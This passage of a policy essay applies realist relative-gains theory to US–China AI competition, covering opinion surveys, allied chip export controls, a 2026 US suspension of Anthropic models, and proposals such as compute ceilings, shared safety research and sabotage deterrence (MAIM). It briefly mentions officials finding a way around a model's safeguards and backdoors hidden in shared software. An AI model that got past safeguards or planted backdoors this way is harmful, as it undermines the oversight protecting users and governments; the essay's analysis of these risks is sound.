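This is good evidence that people consider more than relative gains, though survey respondents give up nothing by their answers and people like to appear decent. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, but weighting their answers to match the American population did not change the main results. For a realist, a bigger limitation is that the experiment described effects on citizens. Someone unwilling to make Chinese families poorer might still be willing to weaken the Chinese army, which is the aim American officials give for their chip controls.

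*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim 2017) reports a different result on relative gains from a random national sample. The survey, conducted in December 2013, asked 2,350 Americans about trade policies that created or destroyed jobs. When a policy created American jobs, average support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the other country gained jobs or lost them (2.78 and 2.74). Under the formula, a policy that creates 100 jobs in each country is worth 100 to the United States, and one that creates 100 American jobs and destroys 100 abroad is worth 100 + 200*k*. Nearly equal support therefore suggests that the average *k* was close to zero. Yeung and Quek's alternative explanation is that the wish to be ahead and the wish not to do harm cancelled each other out.

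Some respondents did prefer the partner to lose, namely those who saw trade as zero-sum or scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how far a person wants some groups to rank above others. They tended to be Republicans. Mutz and Kim illustrate the attitude with an Eastern European folk tale. God offers a peasant called Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks to lose an eye. If losing an eye counts as −1, Vladimir gets −1 and Ivan −2, so under the formula the wish is worth −1 + *k* to Vladimir. He prefers this to no wish only if his *k* is above 1. A defensive positionalist, who minds being behind but takes no pleasure in being ahead, would never make the wish.

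Only 22 per cent of their respondents favoured a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. A government with a *k* of zero would also reject it, because its own country loses in absolute terms. The formula predicts that support would fall further as the number of foreign jobs rose, but support rose very slightly.

How people see an exchange also affects how much they value the other side. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism*, 23 per cent of comments favoured Americans or disparaged foreigners when both countries gained, compared with 53 per cent when the United States lost jobs to its partner. *How Much Is One American Worth?*, which used representative samples of Americans and Canadians, links a lower value on foreigners' jobs to the belief that trade is a competition. If AI is similar, constant talk of a race could lead voters to give more weight to China's gains,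 but opinions on trade alone are not enough to show this.

### Fairness or fear

People may object to a smaller share because it seems unfair, without fearing what the partner will do with the rest. Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, tested this idea in a national survey experiment and found evidence for what they call asymmetric fairness, meaning that Americans care about fairness in trade but do not apply it impartially.

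A model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) shows how close this is to Grieco's view. A person who gets less than someone else subtracts a fraction α of the gap from the value of their own payoff, and a person who gets more subtracts a smaller fraction β. The table compares such a person with two kinds of state that Grieco and his critics discussed, using illustrative weights of 0.5 for α and *k* and 0.25 for β.

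| Motive | Value of 25 when the partner gets 60 | Value of 60 when the partner gets 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric fairness | 7.5 | 51.25 |
| Fear of falling behind | 7.5 | 60 |
| Desire to be ahead | 7.5 | 77.5 |

People with any of the three motives would give the same answer when the partner gains more. Telling the motives apart requires questions about deals in which both countries gain but the respondent's own gains more, and Yeung and Quek asked none. The import limits they asked about did put Americans ahead, but only by hurting foreigners, so reluctance to do harm could explain the answers. Their evidence that people dislike a gap in China's favour is as consistent with a concern for fairness as with fear.

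The distinction would matter in a negotiation. If voters objected to an AI agreement because its terms seemed unfair, a leader might win them over by explaining why the other side deserved more, for example because it had given up more. That explanation would not reassure voters who feared what China could do with a lead.

People also disagree about what fairness means. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes equality, where everyone gets the same, from equity, where rewards match contributions. People who care about equality tend to support policies that maximise joint gains, including free trade, while those who care about equity tend to support policies that maximise relative gains, including protectionism. Both patterns hold after controlling for party and ideology, but these correlations do not show that ideas of fairness cause the policy views. An American who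 believes in equity could oppose an AI limit that let China catch up, arguing that American companies had done more of the work.

Americans also differ in how much they fear falling behind. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a new analysis of answers from 2,674 white and Black respondents to Brutger and Rathbun's survey. The full study, *Fairness According to Whom?*, reports that Black Americans were less concerned about falling behind other countries and more likely to judge a deal by whether it treated both sides equally, which made them more supportive of agreements that benefited both. It attributes this to their different experience of American institutions. Other differences between the groups could contribute, because researchers cannot assign race at random. But international anarchy cannot explain why the groups differ, because both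 live in the same country and face the same foreign rivals.

### Polls on AI

Polls about AI seldom ask people to weigh their country's gain against a rival's. Most ask about speed and safety, and the alternatives they offer vary widely. The wordings below are paraphrased.

| Poll of Americans | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
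| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | Develop it as quickly as possible | 64% to 5% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building very powerful AI, through safety restrictions and strict testing | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |

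The fast option did best in the poll that mentioned China. The comparison is rough, because the polls also differed in other ways, including what they asked people to give up and who sponsored them. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for more caution. The Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, aims to strengthen American competitiveness in technology, so the large majority for safety rules in its poll is less likely to reflect the sponsor's preferences.

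None of these results shows that Americans would accept a relative loss. Gallup's question did not mention other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the cautious option had the United States use its lead to hold everyone else back, so a person with a high *k* could readily choose it. People can also support caution at home and still reject any agreement that lets China catch up.

A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to the realist question. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average people agreed weakly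 with both, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other.

All four surveys were also taken before the incidents of 2026 and the companies' calls for a slower pace. Opinion may have changed since, though not necessarily in favour of agreement with China. The news that AI agents could break into companies may have made people afraid of foreign agents as well as their own country's.

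Evidence from outside the United States is scarcer and less direct. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. This distrust relates more to the fear of cheating than to relative gains. Pew did not poll people in China, but a 2024 Ipsos survey did, and found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The figures suggest that Chinese leaders face less public pressure than American leaders to slow AI development, but they do not show how Chinese citizens would judge a limit that bound both countries.

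### Officials and experts

Few published surveys cover the people who would negotiate or approve an agreement on AI. Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 and found that 56 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, compared with 58 per cent of the public. But the experts were people who worked on AI or studied it rather than diplomats or defence officials, and the question was about domestic rules.

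Research on other subjects suggests that the public's views are some guide to those of officials. Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the general public, and found that scholars had overstated the differences. Elites generally responded to new information in the same direction as everyone else. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from characteristics such as education and sex, not from special knowledge of foreign affairs. This makes it more likely that officials also dislike a gap in a rival's favour, but it leaves open how much they dislike it when the gap concerns military power and they have read the intelligence reports.

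Officials also respond to voters. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied the information they gave about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected serious political damage if they went against public opinion. Public attitudes to a rival's gains could therefore constrain a government even if its leaders did not share them.

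### Why a citizen's preference is weak evidence about a state

A state's *k* may differ from the average among its citizens. Suppose 30 per cent of voters have a *k* of 1 and the rest have a *k* of zero. At the average of 0.3, the deal that gives A 25 and B 60 is worth 14.5 to A, so A should accept it. A government that depends on the 30 per cent would value the same deal at −10 and refuse. Mutz and Kim's national average hid a minority that wanted the partner to lose, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

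Realists can also object that the experiments measure the wrong thing. Waltz and Powell both trace the concern for relative gains to a state's circumstances, regardless of how its people feel. Public attitudes toward a rival's gains therefore don't confirm or refute either theory. The experiments do count against a looser claim, common in political speeches, that voters will not tolerate a deal in which China gains more.

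American policy on AI illustrates the gap between public opinion and official decisions. In a 2025 Gallup poll, four fifths of respondents preferred safety rules to faster development, but President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Voters may care too little about the issue to punish him for it, or may trust him to balance safety and speed. In China, where citizens cannot vote their leaders out, public opinion has even less direct effect on such decisions.

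Researchers could get better evidence by showing officials agreements in which both countries' numerical gains vary at random, and measuring how much each unit changes the officials' support. They could then calculate *k* using Grieco's formula in its rearranged form, (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. If an extra unit for the official's own country raises support by *b*, and an extra unit for the rival lowers it by *c*, then *k* is *c*/(*b* − *c*). For example, if *b* is 3 percentage points and *c* is 1, *k* is 0.5. Neither Grieco nor Lieshout provided this measurement, and researchers could make it before a government had to decide on an agreement.

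The same experiment could test the claim that a shared catastrophic risk overrides competition. Some officials would read that the agreement reduced the chance of a disaster from 15 to 5 per cent, and others that it left the risk unchanged. The division of gains would be the same for both groups. Advocates of restraint would expect the first group to accept gaps that the second refused. Realists would expect this only where officials also believed that the other side would comply, so the researchers would need to vary the quality of monitoring too.

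Answers to hypothetical questions would still be weaker evidence than decisions with real consequences. Internal records of a negotiation would be the best source, because they show which terms officials preferred when they expected their choice to take effect. Historians of SALT had such records for the American side. Historians of AI would have to wait for governments to negotiate limits, and then, as usual, several more decades for them to release the papers.

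## Disputes among allies over who gains from AI

The Americans in Rousseau's survey were less willing to let Japan, an ally, gain more from trade than they were to let Russia. Realists disagree about whether governments also mind an ally's gains. Grieco thought they do, because a friend that gains more from a deal today may become an enemy later. By 1990 he made an exception only for allies facing a clear and immediate threat.

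Joanne Gowa reached almost the opposite conclusion from similar premises in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both partners richer, and each can spend some of the gain on its armed forces. This is a danger between rivals, but an ally's stronger forces help to protect its partner. In Grieco's formula, a state that sees its ally this way has a negative *k*. At a *k* of −0.2, the deal that gives A 25 and B 60 is worth 32 to A, compared with 25 if A cared only about its own gain. Gowa expected trade among allies to be freest when two great powers dominate, because their allies are then less likely to change sides. If AI is mainly a contest between the United States and China, her theory suggests that Washington should share it readily with its allies.

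### Trade quarrels of the 1980s

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979. These barriers are rules other than import taxes that keep out foreign goods, such as a requirement that ministries buy from national suppliers. The United States and the European Community accepted the codes. The code on how customs officers value goods worked fairly well, but those on government purchasing and technical standards ran into trouble. Grieco attributed much of the trouble to the Community's fear that American firms would gain more. Fear of cheating could not easily explain the difference, since the same governments dealt with one another repeatedly under all the codes.

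His cases show allies quarrelling over shares of the gains, but not that they feared each other's future power. The Community may only have wanted to protect its own electronics and telecommunications firms. Liberman complained about confusing these two motives.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined American policy towards Japan in three industries. In 1988 Japan agreed to develop its FS-X fighter jointly with the United States, based on the American F-16. The following year members of Congress and Commerce Department officials objected that Japan would use what it learned to build a civil aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush's administration reopened the deal, secured about 40 per cent of the production work for American firms and held back some of the software. It also threatened trade sanctions until Japan let foreign companies compete for most government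 satellite orders. It refused a request from American electronics firms for more than a billion dollars in federal help to catch up with Japan in high-definition television.

Mastanduno found concern about Japan's relative gains in all three cases, but it shaped policy on aircraft and satellites much more than on television. Much depended on which officials controlled the decision and whether they believed government should support particular industries. The timing also fits Grieco's exception for allies under threat, since American complaints grew louder as the Soviet danger receded.

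### What a refusal reveals

Disputes among allies over AI usually involve a third country, because some of what an ally gains may leak to China. Suppose the United States would earn 10 by selling an ally chips worth 30 to whoever uses them, and some of the chips would end up in China. If the United States counts each unit that China gains as a loss of 1, whether it sells depends on the weight it gives to each unit that the ally gains, as the table shows.

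| Weight on the ally's gain | Value of the sale if nothing leaks | Largest share that can leak before the sale is not worth making |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (the ally's strength helps) | 16 | 44% |
| 0 | 10 | 33% |
| −0.2 | 4 | 17% |
| −0.4 | −2 | None |

A government that puts a weight of −0.2 on its ally's gain refuses the sale if a fifth of the chips would leak. A government that puts zero weight on that gain also refuses if it expects 40 per cent to leak. An outsider cannot tell the two apart from the refusal alone. If the ally then adopts controls that stop the leak, the government that feared leakage will relent, but one that minds the ally's gain strongly enough will still refuse. One sign of commercial interest is an exemption for a country's own firms that foreign firms with equally good controls cannot get.

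### Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 not to let ASML sell these machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. After the United States barred American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced factories in October 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar limits on older equipment. Both agreed in early 2023, and their rules took effect that year.

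American toolmakers stood to gain from this, or at least to lose less. Suppose American and Dutch companies each earn 10 from such sales, and the Dutch could take over all the American business. If the United States withdraws alone, it loses 10, the Netherlands gains 10 and China still gets its machines. By Grieco's formula, this outcome is worth −10 − 20*k* to Washington. If both withdraw, each loses 10, so there is no gap between them, and China does not get the machines. Any concern about Dutch gains therefore gives Washington another reason to want a joint embargo. The Dutch bear most of the cost of moving to a joint embargo, since they lose 10 instead of gaining 10.

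In December 2024 Washington claimed authority over more equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The stated aim, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI. The same package added 140 entities to a trade blacklist, and Holland & Knight (2024) notes that some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. But the new equipment rules exempted Dutch and Japanese exports because those countries had their own controls.

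Leakage explains this case best, since an ally could avoid the American rules by adopting equivalent ones. Washington did nothing to reduce ASML's sales outside China, as it might have done if it were worried about Dutch power. Commercial motives probably played some part. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the restrictions were becoming more economically motivated, though his company had an interest in saying so.

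### Ranking allies in tiers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, which they could raise by accepting security conditions. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) adds that the rule controlled exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

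The ranking split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle group with Saudi Arabia and India. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the ranking's official purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safeguards. This concern about leakage explains the security conditions.

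Concern about smuggling explains only part of the rule. An American cloud company that met the conditions for building data centres widely abroad still had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. A company that has satisfied the security rules poses much the same smuggling risk whether it has 5 or 10 per cent of its chips in Poland. These limits make more sense as an attempt to keep the United States ahead of every other country, including its allies, though officials may also have worried about what a host government could do with data centres in its territory.

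Commercial interest explains the withdrawal of the rule better than it explains the rule itself. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, complaining that it would stifle American innovation and demote dozens of countries to second-class status. Nvidia had opposed the rule, and that week Trump was visiting the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group, wanted to buy large numbers of chips. According to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, because the rule was not replaced, data centres could multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power remotely.

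### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials believed they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

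Until then, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Japan, India and South Korea, had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that European banks were not among these organisations.

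Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies happened to meet in France three days later. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", countries or companies, renewed access to American models, partly to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Gowa's argument would support such a scheme, because a Chinese attack on a European bank could also harm American ones. The summit ended without a deal, and Clubic reports that Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption. Later that month the American government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

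American organisations therefore got back a tool for finding software flaws some days before their foreign counterparts. A realist could call this a relative gain over allies, but the order was a poor way to get one, because it also took the models from Americans and left comparable OpenAI systems on sale abroad. Commercial interest is an even weaker explanation for the order, which hurt a leading American exporter.

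Fear of misuse explains the order better. Cybersecurity News (2026) traces the order to worries that executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised about diversion and weak safeguards. But that fear doesn't explain why the government treated a British hospital like a Chinese intelligence agency. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that a government willing to sell China advanced chips would ban Britain from using America's best models. Ball could not tell whether the cause was extreme hawkishness or a campaign against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may explain why the order named only one company. Grieco's formula can't account for such a motive because it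 treats a state as a single actor.

### Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

The November 2026 rule on chips and foreign data centres requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if they report their shipments. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Singapore a close military partner, while Malaysia and Indonesia align with neither the United States nor China.

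The Commerce Department said the five countries presented a higher-than-normal risk that chips would be diverted, but CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* notes that the department did not explain why it chose each one. There was reason for suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that denies diverting chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that prosecutors in another case alleged that smugglers had used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.

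Singapore offered to help American officials with checks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued that most of the chips Nvidia records as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the company's chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Under the rule, American officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls when they decide on a licence. This condition, like the treatment of Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, suggests that the United States fears leakage.

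An exemption for American firms lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German operator has to apply for each shipment of chips. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He also expects organisations that want to own their chips, such as telecommunications companies, research institutes and national AI projects, to have more trouble than those that rent from American clouds.

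Commercial interest probably explains the exemption for American companies better than security does, because a Japanese operator with equally strict controls must still ask for a licence. Washington can defend the exemption on security grounds, since American courts can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But the United States has little reason to fear Singapore's power, and it has reason to want the region to depend on American data centres, because it could later use that dependence as leverage.

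The bureaucratic politics resembled those Mastanduno described, with the roles reversed. In 1989 the Commerce Department wanted tougher terms for Japan, whereas in 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tighter controls. Nvidia also lobbied against the rule. Such a rule can reflect who won an argument in Washington more than how much the United States minds others' gains.

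### Europe's attempt to depend less on America

A week before the June suspension, the European Commission published plans for what it called technological sovereignty, including laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, and large computing centres known as AI gigafactories. The suspension gave these plans a concrete example. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. She had made the same complaint about the American tiers in January 2025.

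European companies would gain most from these policies. In June, Mistral, the leading French AI developer, was reportedly trying to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, proposed a law favouring European technology, according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which draws on Politico. Some of Europe's sovereignty policy is therefore ordinary industrial policy, as some American policy towards Japan was in the 1980s.

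The European plans respond mainly to Washington's ability to cut Europe off, which European leaders objected to more than the size of America's lead. Fear of leakage to China has little to do with the plans. The main concern is therefore not quite one of relative gains, and Waltz treated it separately. He argued that a weak state under anarchy avoids depending on others, as well as deals that favour them, because a supplier can use that dependence to force obedience. A gap of any size can be tolerable if the stronger side cannot use it as a threat.

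Experts disagree about what Europe should do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for Airbus-style joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and would secure access to them through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral has fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power supply it would need.

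Many European companies also still rely on American technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes a deal between the French defence company Thales and Google to provide a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. Companies benefit immediately from the best American tools, while the harm from dependence falls on their governments, and only if Washington uses its power again.

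### Facing China together

Snidal's argument about third parties should favour a coalition against China, since countries that share AI can all move ahead of one left outside. A European government that fears China far more than the United States is well below the 42 per cent level of concern at which a state would refuse the 25-to-60 deal. The June order probably moved some governments closer to that level, and a similar order that lasted a year could push them past it.

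Eduardo Araral of the National University of Singapore told CNA that Southeast Asian governments should keep their options open rather than choose between the United States and China. These governments see an American-led coalition as a supplier that sets conditions, not as an alliance against an enemy. They will probably enforce its rules if doing so gets them chips. The exemption for American firms weakens that incentive, because a Singaporean operator remains at a disadvantage even with a perfect compliance record.

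The same problem would affect Amodei's proposed agreement among democracies to slow AI development. It would preserve the American lead over Europe and Japan as well as over China, so Washington would need to offer its allies something in return. Access to American models is the obvious offer, but under anarchy nobody can make Washington keep providing it. French President Emmanuel Macron made a commercial version of this point at the G7, saying that nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

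An ally can enforce such a bargain itself if it has something to withhold. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and Japan has materials and tools that American chip companies cannot easily replace. Röttger's trade threats would give the European Union similar leverage. Each side could then retaliate if the other broke its promise. Allies without such leverage have more reason to build their own AI. If Europe built models at the frontier, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover nearly all frontier models, and any limit would also need Europe's consent.

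## Forms of restraint that leave the balance of power intact

A realist can accept a limit on AI only if it leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged and lets each side discover a violation in time to respond. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner 2025) argues that American and Chinese interests align at the extremes, since neither country would survive human extinction and both could share in very large benefits. Between those extremes, their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. A realist should therefore find restraint easiest to accept where it guards against catastrophe and hardly affects relative power.

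### Safety research that rivals could share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each country was safer if the other's bombs could not go off by accident, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

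Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and examine four areas of AI safety for four dangers of working with a rival. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than it helps the state, expose secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

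| Area | What rivals might share | A leading danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much compute trained a model | Exposing details of chips and data centres | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Definitions of an AI incident, safety standards | A state steers the standards to suit its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, a joint computing cluster | The rival uses the tools to build stronger AI | More challenging |
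| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Techniques for testing a model also improve it | More challenging |

Verification ranks well partly because an inspector can often confirm what the other side has already claimed without learning much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations rank lower because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their methods can also help developers improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction in.

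The ranking is based on judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to weigh the benefits of each area. The work that is easiest to share often has little effect. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would help the new channel between Washington and Beijing but would not slow development. Research on verification could matter much more, because limits on development depend on it.

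Shared safety research could also make a pause last longer. In Gan's main example, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. If both also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months, because it is safer and so worth more to each of them. Gan assumes that safety research does not improve capability, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that some of it does, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

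### Freezes, equal cuts and equal ceilings

Suppose the United States has 60 units of AI compute and China has 20. The last two columns of the table show the results of Grieco's formula for each country's compute, with a *k* of 1.

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio | Gap | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 | 40 | 100 | −20 |
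| Halve both | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If all three limits reduced the danger of catastrophe equally, the United States would want the freeze and China would want the equal ceiling. If its *k* were above 0.5, China would even prefer halving to the freeze, although it would lose half its chips.

Washington could defend a freeze as fair because it leaves both countries where they stand, and Beijing could defend equal ceilings as fair because equals should have equal limits. The superpowers had the same argument over launchers in the 1970s, but they had reached rough parity by then, so equal ceilings required neither side to give up very much. An equal ceiling of 20 units on chips would require the United States to give up 40 and China none. A ceiling of 60 would let the United States keep all its chips, but it would also let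 China triple its own.

The two governments would also disagree about what to count. If capability depends on how many times a country can double its compute, the ratio matters, and halving both countries' compute leaves the American lead unchanged. If power depends on how many AI systems a country can run at once, the absolute gap matters, and the same cut halves that lead. Negotiators would also have to decide whether chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count as Chinese, a dispute similar to the one over American aircraft in Europe, which the Soviet Union wanted to count.

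Some proposals limit the size of each training run instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep current applications available. Suppose no run could use more than 5 units at a time. Both countries could train models of the largest permitted size, but the United States could train twelve at once and China four. Washington would keep its advantage in running AI, while Beijing would no longer face American models larger than its own.

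The spare chips could still speed up research on better algorithms, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers caps on all the compute in a country's data centres. It also describes a mutual veto, under which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew an operating licence. Both blocs would formally have the same power, but the one that relied more on AI would lose more in a shutdown.

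Equal compute would also make cheating more dangerous. The follower in Gan's main example needs 12 months of secret work to catch a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An enforced ceiling that stopped both countries from adding chips would allow somewhat more time. Even so, a realist in Washington could object to equality because it removes the lead and leaves less time to respond.

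The same difficulty affects Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. As Gan describes the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. A five-year pause is far longer than Gan's main example can sustain, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

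### Paying the side that gives up more

Unequal limits might be acceptable if one side compensated the other. Scher and Thiergart imagine that an American company, working with the government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments agree on limits that bind mainly the United States, and China inspects. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of American economic growth. The United States would accept both slowing down and compensating China only because the alternative might be nuclear war.

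A payment for accepting a freeze is easier to imagine. Suppose the United States keeps its 60 units and offers China something worth 10. If it pays in chips, the totals become 50 and 30, and the gap falls from 40 to 20. With a *k* of 1, the United States loses 30, which is the 10 it hands over plus the 20 by which its lead shrinks. If it pays in market access, and China can turn only a fifth of the benefit into military strength, the lead shrinks by 2 and the United States loses 12.

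Washington would therefore rather compensate China with market access. But Beijing objects to the freeze because it leaves China weaker, and market access would do little to change that. The compensation that least worries the side giving it also does the least to ease the other side's fear.

A state that compensates another can also misjudge what the recipient will do. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. A government that hands over an old AI model cannot take it back, so it would probably prefer to give access through its own data centres, which it can cut off. The recipient would prefer to own the model so that it cannot lose access, especially after the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. Chips have a similar problem, since Chinese companies have ordered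 few H200s even though they are allowed to buy them.

States can also compensate a rival by restraining themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. In return, the two larger powers promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific possessions, which made Japan safer without giving it more ships. The bargain held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

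### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that requires no trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang had called on America to win the "AI War" less than two months before the paper appeared.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from anarchy, under which states try to preserve their relative power. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected sabotage would not try to build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

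A rival could begin by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt their data or models so that training gave disappointing results. If that failed, it could attack data centres openly, first by using cyber weapons against their cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, by bombing them. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

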